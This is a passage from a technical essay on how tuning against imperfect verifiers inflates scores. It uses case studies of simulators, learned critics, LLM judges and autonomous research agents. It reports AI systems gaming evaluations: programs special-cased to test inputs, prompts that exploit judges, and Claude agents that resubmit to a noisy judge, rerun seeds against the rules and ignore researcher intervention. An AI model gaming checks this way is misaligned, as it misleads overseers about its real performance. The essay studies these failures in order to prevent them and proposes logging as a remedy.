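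A short summary can also transmit a verifier error, because a few words are enough to describe the habit of passing close behind seated people.

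## Selecting for mistakes that fresh data do not remove

The image benchmarks that survived years of tuning had mostly correct labels, so a model's score could mislead mainly through sampling error, when the test happened to contain images that suited the model. New images removed that advantage. A simulator can also be wrong in the same way every time, like the one in which seated people never move. A planner that exploits such an error keeps scoring well in every new home the team simulates.

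A larger test can make such an error more convincing. Suppose the new planner gains 1.5 undeserved points per chore over the old one, and the difference between the planners varies from chore to chore with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 chores, the average difference has a standard error of 2 points, so the false gain is hard to distinguish from noise. With 10,000 chores, the standard error is 0.2 points, and the false gain looks like a well-established improvement because it is more than seven times the standard error. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) makes the same point about training on a learned reward, where averaging over more trajectories reduces the variance but not any systematic bias.

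Setting data aside does not solve this either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model fitted to data becomes more accurate on average as the data grow, and gives almost the same answers on every fresh sample, but still overestimates the benefit of the decisions chosen with it. The overestimate doesn't shrink with more data, and splitting the sample reproduces it because a model fitted to the other half makes the same mistake.

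### Verifiers that err in one direction

Learned simulators make errors of this kind. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares world models on two-armed robot tasks, using action sequences from four controllers. When a grasp failed, the baseline models often generated video of the robot completing the task anyway. The line fitted to the baselines' predictions implies that a controller that always fails would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would get roughly the right score. A developer tuning a weak controller in such a model would have little reason to fix its grasp.

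The error can also penalise good controllers. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight robot controllers from the same 300 starting positions in a standard simulator and in two learned world models. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly. The other model underestimated the three best by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. They succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time in the simulator, but the model predicted about 67%, 69% and 67%, so a developer using it to choose among the three would have picked the second best. With 300 runs, chance could explain the differences between the predictions, but not the underestimates.

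Language models that judge other models' work make consistent errors. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an AI system has completed a task on a computer. Two thirds of all their errors were accepting an incomplete task as a success, and this was the most common error for every judge. The verdicts depended much more on the system's account of its work than on the screenshots. A prompt telling the system to end every run with a confident report of success would probably raise its score on any set of tasks.

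### Choosing controllers with a learned critic

Offline reinforcement learning has faced this problem for years. Researchers in this field train a controller on a fixed log of past behaviour, because letting an untested one run a car or a hospital ward would be dangerous. They must also choose hyperparameters without running the resulting controllers, so they often rely on a critic, a network that estimates how much reward a controller would collect.

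Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested how well this works in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each of several simulated tasks, they trained 256 controllers with different settings, ranked them by their critics' estimates, and ran each one for 100 episodes to measure its actual performance. They used three training methods. Behaviour cloning copies the actions in the log and ignores the critic. CRR also copies logged actions but favours those that the critic rates highly. D4PG chooses whatever actions the critic rates highest, whether or not the log contains anything similar.

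The critics overestimated nearly every controller. They overestimated D4PG's the most and behaviour cloning's the least, although all the critics learned by the same rule. On tasks with a simulated humanoid body, D4PG appeared to produce the best controllers but produced the worst.

The team then trained a new critic for each finished controller, using the same log. This greatly reduced the overestimates, but the scores for D4PG's humanoid controllers were still much too high. For the two methods that stay close to the logged actions, the new critics' rankings had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks. Paine and colleagues concluded, optimistically, that choosing hyperparameters offline was within reach.

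Their procedure was closer to picking from a fixed list than to the robot developer's tuning loop, since no result influenced which settings they tried next. The worst errors also arose before anyone chose between controllers, because D4PG had trained each controller to raise its critic's estimates. Choosing among controllers by a critic's score worked fairly well when they had not been optimised so directly against a critic.

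Later results are mixed. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies the same workflow to a controller that holds buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. In simulation, the intervals between buses varied by 96 seconds under the best controller, and by 125, 111, 117, 98 and 113 seconds under the five that the critics ranked highest. Testing all five would have found one nearly as good as the best, but the top-ranked one was the worst of the five, although it held buses for less time than the best controller. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead tunes with a learned model of the environment, and warns that the model's estimates of a controller's value will probably be inaccurate when the controller comes from a standard method.

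Many researchers avoided the problem by tuning in the real test environment. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues found in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) that published methods often relied on extensive, undocumented tuning of this kind. Tuning there keeps the critic's errors out of the choice of settings, but it requires access to the environment, which offline learning is supposed to do without.

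### Programs that fit their test

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied a search much more like the robot developer's. A language model revised GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, to make them faster. It revised each program for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round it saw detailed measurements of speed and correctness on a few test cases, such as particular problem sizes, and the system kept the new version only if its score improved. Gallego then ran the final program once on a case not used in the search.

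Of the 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster on the test cases, 16 were not both correct and at least 5% faster on the held-out case. Gallego examined all sixteen:

| Why the gain did not carry over | Programs | Example: speed on test cases and on the held-out case, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Program optimised only for the cases in the test | 9 | 8.14 times, then 0.90 times |
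| Wrong answers from code that the test never ran | 2 | 36.5 times, then incorrect |
| Strategy suited to the statistics of the test data | 3 | 6.87 times, then 1.02 times |
| Held-out case already near the hardware's limit | 2 | 1.40 times, then 1.01 times |

Nobody had told the models to exploit the test. In the first example, every test case had a certain parameter equal to 2, so the model wrote a fast routine for that value and left a slow one for all others. The instructions forbade hard-coding such values, but the program didn't break this rule because it read the value at run time and then chose the routine. In another program, which had no special case, the model had rewritten a shared routine. This change doubled the speed on the test cases but cut it to a third on the held-out case, where the program used the routine more heavily.

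The failure rate leaves out four programs that passed because the task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out case and the models wrote special code for it. Counting those four and excluding the two harmless failures, 18 of 53 programs (34%) were fitted to the evaluation. When Gallego repeated those searches without the disclosures, that special code disappeared. The overall pass rate did not change, but one model's program for the held-out case fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original speed.

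Timing the programs again would not have revealed the problem, because the measurements were accurate and the programs really were faster on the test cases. The test misled the search because it covered so few cases, which puts this example somewhere between an ordinary test set and a faulty simulator. New cases can expose the problem, but only if they vary something that the test had kept the same. Gallego also applies the reasoning about the tree of reachable configurations to estimate how many randomly drawn cases would guarantee that a score is right to within a tenth of its range. Ten rounds of yes-or-no feedback would require about 530 cases, and ten rounds of the detailed feedback that the models received would require about 67,000, while the typical test had three.

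Like a developer's loop, the search keeps each change that improves the score and uses earlier results to guide the next attempt. But a program can check which case it is running more precisely than a household planner's prompt can, and a human programmer might have been reluctant to write code for "the benchmark case". The study is also small. If the 53 results were independent, the 30% failure rate would have a 95% interval of about 20% to 44%. When Gallego repeated the search behind the first example, the model found a different special case, and the program was again about 11% slower than the original on the held-out case.

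### Prompts that fit their judge

Prompt tuning has produced both ordinary overfitting and fitting to a verifier's fixed errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt tuning for contract review and other commercial work. In one case, a language model judged whether the system's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The tuning program added a standard opening to every explanation, full of terms that the judge rated highly. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects didn't change. The same opening would presumably have raised the pass rate on new contracts too.

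Wahi's team tuned a judge's prompt on 15 collections of code until the judge agreed with the reference scores 80% of the time. On all 54 collections, agreement was 51.9%. Fresh data did expose the problem in this case, but part of the drop may be due to a change in who set the reference scores, since human experts scored the first 15 collections and a language model scored the rest.

Tuning can also make a system worse at its job. In one case, a software bug had labelled some contracts acceptable even though they lacked required tax clauses. When the system correctly flagged the missing clauses, this counted as an error, so the tuning program removed the tax-clause rules from the system's prompt.

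Wahi's best evidence of real improvement comes from a suite of 100 contract cases, with 81 used for tuning and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases, which is good evidence that the gain did not come from memorising cases. But a language model judged both groups, so a trick that worked on the judge would also have produced similar gains in both. Wahi notes in a later paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), that testing on new inputs with the same biased judge can reveal memorisation but miss a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere.

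A larger experiment has the same limitation. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts on 300 questions from Swiss law exams and tested them on 2,541 others. On the new questions, the judge used in tuning scored the tuned prompts 2.8 to 6.7 points higher than the original. Luck can't explain gains of that size on so many questions, but they could come from better legal reasoning or a better fit to the judge. A second judge also scored the tuned prompts higher, by varying amounts, and no human graded the answers.

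### Reading the exploit in the prompt

One advantage of an optimised prompt over a trained network is that people can read it. Biddulph and Carroll tested how much this helps in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). They used GEPA, a program in which one language model answers questions and a second sees the answers and their rewards and proposes better instructions. The program keeps the instructions that score best. They ran it on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. The first rewarded following a hint towards the wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. The second rewarded agreeing with mistaken users, but only if they seemed trusting. In the third, a model critiqued its own word puzzles and scored higher if it did not mention their flaws.

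Prompts that led to frequent exploitation of the reward usually described the exploit openly. One instructed the model to check each user's history, then debunk strange beliefs if the user consults professionals and validate them if the user takes advice on trust. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards exploited them at similar rates but described the exploits less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the instructions that described the exploits reduced exploitation and generally improved real performance. In a few cases, some exploitation remained because other wording in the prompt encouraged it indirectly.

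GEPA's cycle is much like what the robot developer did by hand, which was to look at the results and keep the best version. However, the faults in the rewards were unusually large, exploiting them raised scores unusually far, and human developers are unlikely to write an instruction to endorse delusions. They are more likely to keep a harmless-looking sentence because the score went up, as Silver did with the story prompt. The robot's sample plan is even worse, because it shows the robot passing behind a chair with no explanation of why this earns points. Biddulph and Carroll also found that a prompt might not mention an exploit that the model already used before tuning.

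### Choosing with a test and training on it

The systems in these examples optimised against the verifier more directly than a person does by running a trial and looking at the score. D4PG adjusted its controllers to raise the critics' estimates, and language models wrote programs and prompts after studying detailed feedback. Some alignment researchers consider this difference crucial. They argue that a test for misalignment remains useful for choosing between finished systems, even though training on it would make it worthless.

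Suppose 10% of a team's training ideas lead to a good system, meaning one that would behave as its developers intend. The team has a test that 90% of good systems pass and 90% of bad systems fail. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 produce good systems, of which 90 pass. The other 900 produce bad systems, of which 90 also pass. A system that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good.

If the team trains its systems to pass the test, the test may lose all its value. When a slight adjustment would let a bad system pass, training will probably make that adjustment and leave the system bad. Nearly every system then passes, so a system that passes still has only a 10% chance of being good, the same as any other.

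Now suppose the team uses the test only at the end. If a system fails, the team discards it and tries another idea at random, until one passes. Each attempt has an 18% chance of passing, made up of 9% for a good system and 9% for a bad one, so the chance that the first pass comes on attempt k is

good system: 0.82^(k − 1) × 0.09

bad system: 0.82^(k − 1) × 0.09

A system that passes has a 50% chance of being good, whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth, because earlier failures did not influence later attempts. As with any accept-or-reject verifier, more attempts still raise the chance of deploying a bad system, here from 9% with one attempt to 43% with up to ten.

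Adaptive tuning falls between these two cases. A developer who studies why a system failed may remove the fault or only the signs of it that the test detects. Suppose tuning leaves the share of good systems at 10% but lets half of the bad ones pass. Out of 1,000 systems, 90 of the 100 good ones and 450 of the 900 bad ones pass, so about 17% of the passing systems are good.

| How the team uses the test | Good systems that pass | Bad systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is good |
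|---|---|---|---|
| Tries independent ideas until one passes | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Adjusts its ideas in response to results | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| Trains until everything passes | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The 50% pass rate for bad systems in the middle row is an assumption. A developer who mostly repairs real faults would do better, and one who sees exactly what the test measures might do worse.

A second test on fresh data helps only if the first test's errors were random. In the independent case, 81 of the 90 good systems that passed would pass again, but only 9 of the 90 bad ones would, so the chance that a system passing both tests is good rises to 90%. If the bad systems passed because of a fixed weakness in the test, however, all of them will pass again. If the good ones do too, the chance stays at 50% no matter how often the team repeats the test.

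### When the number of failures matters

A team that tries independent ideas needs to report its failures unless everybody knows in advance that 10% of the ideas are good. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the problem is manageable and 20% of the team's ideas are good, and a 50% chance that it is too hard and none are. The average is still 10%, and the test is as accurate as before. Each attempt now has a 26% chance of passing if the problem is manageable and a 10% chance if it is too hard, so a long run of failures is evidence that it is too hard.

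| Attempt that first passed | Chance that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50% |
| 6th | 34% |
| 11th | 19% |
| 20th | 4% |

A report that mentioned only the successful attempt would leave readers' estimates at 50% in every row. Nobody in this example tuned anything or responded to a score. The unreported failures matter because they are evidence about how hard the problem is, which real teams don't know in advance.

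This also answers part of an objection to the original argument, that a team's ideas are never really independent. They come from the same people, use the same data and often differ by only a few settings, so if one fails for a deep reason, the rest probably will too. The extreme case is a team that has only one system and repeats a test with random errors until the system passes. After up to twenty tries, a bad system has an 88% chance of passing at least once and a good one has almost certainly passed, so the chance that a passing system is good falls to 11%, close to what it was before any testing.

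The argument also depends on having reasonably good ideas and a reasonably good test. If only 1% of ideas work and good systems are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a passing system has about a 2% chance of being good. Supporters of the argument accept this. They claim that saving the test for the end is better than training on it, though the team's odds may still be poor.

A more important difference for the robot developer is that tuning seldom stops at the first system to pass, and this developer kept the configuration with the highest score. Suppose that, because of flaws in the test, one bad system in 100 scores higher than anything else. A team that stops at the first system to pass ends up with one of these 5% of the time, however many attempts it needs. A team that keeps the highest scorer ends up with one 17% of the time after twenty attempts and 60% of the time after a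 hundred. A developer can therefore avoid one of the main dangers of a long search by setting a pass mark in advance, keeping it fixed, and stopping when a system reaches it.

### The case for using the test earlier

Others have replied that it isn't always better to save the test for the end, because using it during training may produce more good systems. Their reply rests on Bayes' rule, in which odds are the chance of a good system divided by the chance of a bad one:

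odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of good systems ÷ pass rate of bad systems)

Training or tuning on the test usually lowers the ratio of pass rates between good and bad systems, but it may raise the odds that a system is good before the test by more. In the example of adaptive tuning, where bad systems pass half the time, a passing system is again about 50% likely to be good if tuning also raises the share of good systems from 10% to 36%. If tuning raises that share further, it is the better choice. Even training that makes every system pass does no harm if it also makes 60% of them good, because a passing system is then 60% likely to be good. The reply adds that some tests are harder to cheat early in training, when a system is less capable, so training on those tests early may steer the system in a good direction that later training preserves.

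A team trying independent ideas needs an average of 5.6 attempts to get one pass, which is easy with prompts but may be impossible with a large training run. A team that picks its next idea at random also wastes what it could learn from the failures, such as which approaches to abandon.

The bug repair in the robot example was a useful response to a failure, but it is hard to tell whether a given case is like that. Suppose tuning raises the pass rate from 18% to 54%. If it did so only by helping bad systems pass the test, as in the example above, a passing system has a 17% chance of being good. If instead the test is as accurate as before and tuning raised the share of good systems from 10% to 55%, the chance is 92%. No amount of fresh data scored by the same test would distinguish the two cases, because the pass rate would be 54% in both.

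## When AI agents run the tuning loop

The robot developer ran twenty trials by hand, but an AI agent can run hundreds overnight. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, showed this in March 2026 with a program called autoresearch. A person writes instructions in plain text, and a coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model. In the cycle Karpathy (2026) describes, the agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks whether the result improved. The result is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of validation text, so lower is better. The agent keeps the change if the result improved and discards it otherwise, then tries another.

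*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List) describes the plot that Karpathy published at launch, which shows 83 runs and 15 kept changes. The last of the 15 changed the random seed from 42 to 137. A different seed is not a better way to train a model, but the score improved, so the agent kept the change, as its rule required. In another user's published log of a similar run, switching to seed 137 did not help. According to the log, most of the remaining variation came from differences between GPUs.

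A longer run gave better evidence. Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found 20 that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, its training time fell by 11%. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the gains were additive, and the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

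If none of the 700 changes had any effect, about six would still have set a new best by luck. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all 20, and changes that only got lucky in a five-minute run on a small model would not be expected to speed up a larger one. But the 20 changes save only about half a percent each on average, so some of them may do nothing. To find out which, Karpathy would need repeated runs with and without each change. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) takes a similar precaution by first running an unchanged baseline with several seeds, then crediting an agent's improvement only if it clearly exceeds the variation between them.

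### What keep-if-better does to a score

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how much selecting instructions by their score inflates that score. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of tuning items. In a preregistered experiment, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 tuning items than on held-out items. With 256 tuning items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

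Most of the rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. The rule is more misleading when most changes are harmful. Suppose a change makes the robot planner 2 points worse, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 2 points. The change passes 16% of the time, and when it does, it looks like a gain of about 1 point on average.

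If the loop draws fresh test items for every comparison, harmful changes like this can accumulate while the log shows only gains. A loop that reuses its test items has a different problem, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose the current configuration scored 84 by luck but would average 80 on fresh runs. A new configuration that scores 82, and would also average 82 on fresh runs, is rejected even though it is better. Later configurations must also beat the lucky 84 to be accepted. The pattern of errors in the experiments is consistent with lock-in, but the experiments didn't isolate it as the cause.

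Stricter rules for accepting a change did not reliably help. One required the winner on half of the items to win on the other half too, and another weighed each gain against the gain the researchers expected from earlier runs. Neither did better over whole runs than simply keeping any change that improved the score. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

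Choosing a program by its score can also make the idea behind it look better than it is. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, compared programs chosen by a selection process with fresh implementations of the same ideas on 31 classification tasks. The chosen programs were about 0.4 accuracy points better on average. This advantage is small and sensitive to the choice of tasks. In one analysis of programs written by more autonomous agents, it fell from 0.33 points to 0.01 when the team removed one task.

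### Systems that choose by test score

Anyone can see the selection rule in autoresearch, but selection is less visible in other systems. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers about them. Both use a scoring function with access to test-set results to pick the most promising experiment to develop further or report.

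To find out whether test scores affected each system's choice, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 research projects. Within each project, the five experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and asked each system to choose again. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

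| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results about half the time. Validation and test scores usually agree in real projects, so this test shows how much the systems rely on test scores but not how much that reliance inflates the results in a typical paper. The developers of both systems had built in selection by test score, so the systems didn't have to discover it. The developers could remove it by hiding the test scores from the scoring function.

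### Nine agents and a best-seed loop

Agents can also find selection methods that nobody designed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers, from 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

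Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents, which shared findings and code, reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Some of the difference may therefore come from how much the agents searched, as in the comparisons where one method's developers had tuned longer than another's.

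The researchers removed the test labels from the agents' working environment, but the agents could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Because the agent chose each of these models for its test score, some of the fit to the test could have been passed on to the next generation. The agents also found several other exploits, none of which the researchers had predicted.

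Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the exploits only when the limit was extremely tight, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same exploits appeared. Even a tight limit also leaves the best score inflated by luck. If an agent submits equally good models, its best score is too high by an average of 3.2 standard deviations after 1,000 submissions, 2.5 after 100 and 1.5 after ten.

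Part of the agents' gain was real, because their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data after some hyperparameter retuning. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The team then tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by only 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to discover them.

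### Papers frozen before the results

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner restricted the agents much more. They asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. The system froze this paper before anyone saw a result, and a monitoring model rejected any method whose code differed materially from the paper's description.

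A frozen paper prevents an agent from inventing a rationale afterwards, but the agents still chose each new method after seeing how earlier ones had scored, and Chen and colleagues still reported the best-scoring one. They acknowledge that the agents' figure in their comparison with human researchers is "biased upwards" because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. They do not treat the comparison as direct, both for this reason and because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

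The evidence that the methods work is stronger, because the team also tested them on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten problems. The team also used the benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further tests, which used simulated conversations that had played no part in the choice. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in these tests on almost every problem.

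The agents also reran methods hoping for a luckier score, which the rules forbade. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were reruns of the same model. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", so rerunning was rational. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the reruns became a reported result.

Selection also had a subtler effect that the safeguards did not catch. To stop agents from making a model safer but less capable, the evaluator rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop on tests of knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following. Given the number of test questions, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. All ten winning methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but all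 ten scores would rarely fall by chance.

The same thing happened in two week-long runs on larger models, where the evaluator also rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. Both winners barely passed this check. In one run, the highest-scoring method scored 48 on safety but failed the check, while the best method that passed scored 22. When higher scores lie just beyond a limit, a long search tends to end at the limit, where measurement noise determines what passes. The robot team would face this problem if it let an agent maximise completed chores subject to a minimum distance from people.

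### Resubmitting to a noisy judge

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three runs in which teams of four to six Claude agents submitted a couple of hundred findings over about 16 hours. An evaluation that the agents could not inspect scored each submission, and a leaderboard displayed the scores.

In one run, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude was shaping the opinions of AI safety researchers. A language model judged the drafts, and the agents soon worked out that its scores were noisy. They began resubmitting the same text until it got a new high score. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed, but the top score on the leaderboard could have kept rising through luck alone.

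The researchers intervened, but the agents kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different Claude model had much the same result. One agent returned to research after restarting without its earlier conversation, then went back to maximising its score when it lost first place.

Agents can do this even without a noisy language-model judge. In another run, which taught a model made-up concepts and measured its accuracy, one agent decided the score was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row. A programmer who used an agent to improve an image-processing algorithm described a similar case. The instructions said the true goal was performance on a hidden test set and allowed 20 submissions to a separate validation set. The last 13 differed only in their seeds, which wasted most of the allowed submissions without improving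 the hidden test score.

In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score was no longer useful. They then devised harder tests and used them to find a better method. A repeat of the run went the same way. This is only one task, but it fits the argument of Dalrymple and colleagues for specifications that a system can satisfy completely, since an agent that already has the maximum score gains nothing from another lucky result.

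### What the developer built and what the agent found

A developer can read a built-in selection rule in the code before the run starts and calculate roughly how much luck it will add to the score. Selection that the agent comes up with depends on the agent and its instructions, so someone has to look for it in the record of the run. The seed change in autoresearch involved both. Karpathy wrote the rule that kept the change and left the seed open to editing, but the agent chose to change it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists changing seeds and narrowing the validation data as known ways for agents to raise a score without improving anything.

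*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) shows how much can depend on the agent. Agents working unsupervised in the same loop built programs to analyse recordings of Quran recitation. One frontier agent consistently preferred general methods, even when they scored worse. Another drove the error as low as it could, partly by memorising the examples used for scoring. When a paragraph in the instructions disclosed a held-out set, the memorisation stopped and the large gap in scores disappeared. The image-processing agent kept trying seeds despite a similar warning, so developers can't rely on such warnings. The instructions also mattered in Bertran, Roth and Wu's experiment, where the explorers trained on validation examples when told to maximise accuracy at all costs.

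Agents can catch false gains too, if the loop includes the right checks. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes research agents that developed a player for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an online strategy game. Letting the player search through copies of the game seemed to raise its rate of first-place finishes by 23.6 points. But the copies shared the original game's random-number state, so the search revealed what would happen next. The gain disappeared when each copy had a new seed. The agents also kept the best of many saved versions of the player. That version was 1.2 to 2.1 points better on the seeds used to choose it, but 0.7 points worse on new ones.

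Unlike a developer who adjusts prompts for weeks, an agent usually leaves a record of everything it tried, including the failures, but that record can be hard to interpret. At Arcadia Impact, the researcher in charge of the made-up-concepts run first judged that it had gone well, because the score had risen steadily. The team discovered the near-identical submissions only when it copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was working on. The copy answered candidly, though an agent could lie. As each run went on, the agents also described their work in so much private shorthand that the researchers struggled to follow them. Chen and colleagues had logs too long for even a language model to read at once, so their monitor splits each log into chunks, scores every chunk for suspicious behaviour, and summarises the chunk summaries.

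## Recording every trial

An agent's transcripts can be too long for anyone to read, but a log that lets outsiders correct a claim like "best of 16" can be short. The robot team would need one row for each of its twenty trials, with these fields:

| Field | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration hash | A short fingerprint computed from the prompt, settings, seed, model version and code | Spotting reruns, and checking that the deployed planner is the one in the log |
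| Parent | The hash of the configuration that the developer changed | Reconstructing the path of the search |
| Time, and person or agent | When the trial ran and who started it | Adding up the trials of several people who use the same verifier |
| Verifier calls | Every plan scored, with its score | Measuring the whole search, including abandoned runs |
| Feedback shown | A yes-or-no answer, an average, or individual failures | Estimating how far later choices could adapt to the test |
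| Decision and reason | Kept or dropped, and why | Telling bug repairs from changes kept only because the score rose |

It is better to hash the prompt, settings, seed, model and code separately. A hash changes completely when any part of its input changes, so a single hash for the whole configuration wouldn't show whether two trials differ only by seed or use different planners. Each row should also give the simulator and chore versions, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. At Arcadia Impact, agents kept resubmitting the same text to a noisy judge, which identical hashes would quickly have revealed.

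The log also needs a stopping rule, written before the first trial, such as "stop at 80 points or after twenty trials". The rule lets readers work out which trials the developer would have run if the scores had been different, which they can't tell from the logged trials alone.

### Logging at the verifier

A developer's own log can include the reason for each change, but it depends on the developer's memory and honesty. The developer might forget a trial, or decide that a run stopped after ten bad chores doesn't count. If the simulator runs on a server, the server can record every call automatically, including calls from abandoned runs. But the server's log won't contain the developer's reasons, or show which failed plans the developer studied after downloading the results.

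The two logs are most useful together. Suppose each trial runs 100 chores and takes 1,600 calls, and the developer's log lists twenty trials. Those trials account for 32,000 calls, so if the server has recorded 35,200, the log is two trials short. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a run that crashed near the end, but somebody can now ask for it. Matching calls to trials is easier if the server rejects any call that lacks a configuration hash. The comparison doesn't work if the developer has a private copy of the simulator, because calls to the copy never reach the server.

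*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind for AI agents that train language models. The agents register data, start experiments and fetch results through tools that record each action. Every record contains the starting model, the data and settings, the resulting model, the evaluation results and the agent responsible. Links between records show which earlier experiment each model came from. Agents can add records but not remove them. The agents that run experiments receive only overall scores, while separate reviewing agents can examine the details.

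Du and colleagues report no cheating in the system's submissions on their main benchmark, although this may be due more to their limits on what agents could do than to the log. The system still returns the accepted model with the highest score, so its records make the selection visible but do not reduce it.

### The planner's log

A condensed version of the robot team's log might look like this:

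| Trials | Parent | Change | Score | Feedback shown | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | First version | 71 | Average | Kept as a starting point |
| 2 | 1 | Sentence about staying half a metre away | 74 | Average | Kept, higher score |
| 3 | 2 | Higher temperature | 70 | Average | Dropped, lower score |
| 4–9 | 2, then the best so far | New wording and sample plans | Up to 77 | Average and failed plans | Kept whatever raised the score |
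| 10 | Best of 4–9 | Bug repair | 79 | Average and failed plans | Kept, restores the last step of long plans |
| 11–15 | 10 | Other hyperparameters | Up to 80 | Average | Kept the highest score |
| 16–20 | Best of 11–15 | New seeds | 76, 84, 78, 79, 75 | Average | Kept the highest score |

The team can now replace "best of 16" with a fuller statement:

> The planner writes 16 plans per chore and uses the one that the simulator scores highest. The team tried 20 configurations on the same 100 chores with the same simulator, which scored 320 plans per chore, and chose the configuration with the highest average. Earlier scores influenced later trials, and the developer also watched failed plans in trials 4 to 10. The last five trials differed only by seed and averaged 78.4. The reported 84 is the highest of these five scores. The team set no stopping rule and has no score from a held-out verifier.

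A reader of this statement can raise the upper bound on rare failures from 0.16% to 3.2%, and can see that another seed would probably score about 78 on these chores, not 84. The log also helps find verifier error. The developer had a reason to fix the bug that didn't depend on the simulator, but kept the sample plans only because the score went up, so an inspector with limited time on a real robot should test those plans first.

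### Expected best score for a given number of trials

With every score on record, a team can also report how the best score depends on the number of trials. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose a formula for this. Sort the scores of all B trials from lowest to highest, v_1 to v_B. If somebody draws n of these scores at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that all of them are at or below v_i is (i/B)^n. The chance that v_i is the highest is therefore (i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n, and the expected best score is

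v_1 × [(1/B)^n − 0] + v_2 × [(2/B)^n − (1/B)^n] + … + v_B × [1 − ((B − 1)/B)^n]

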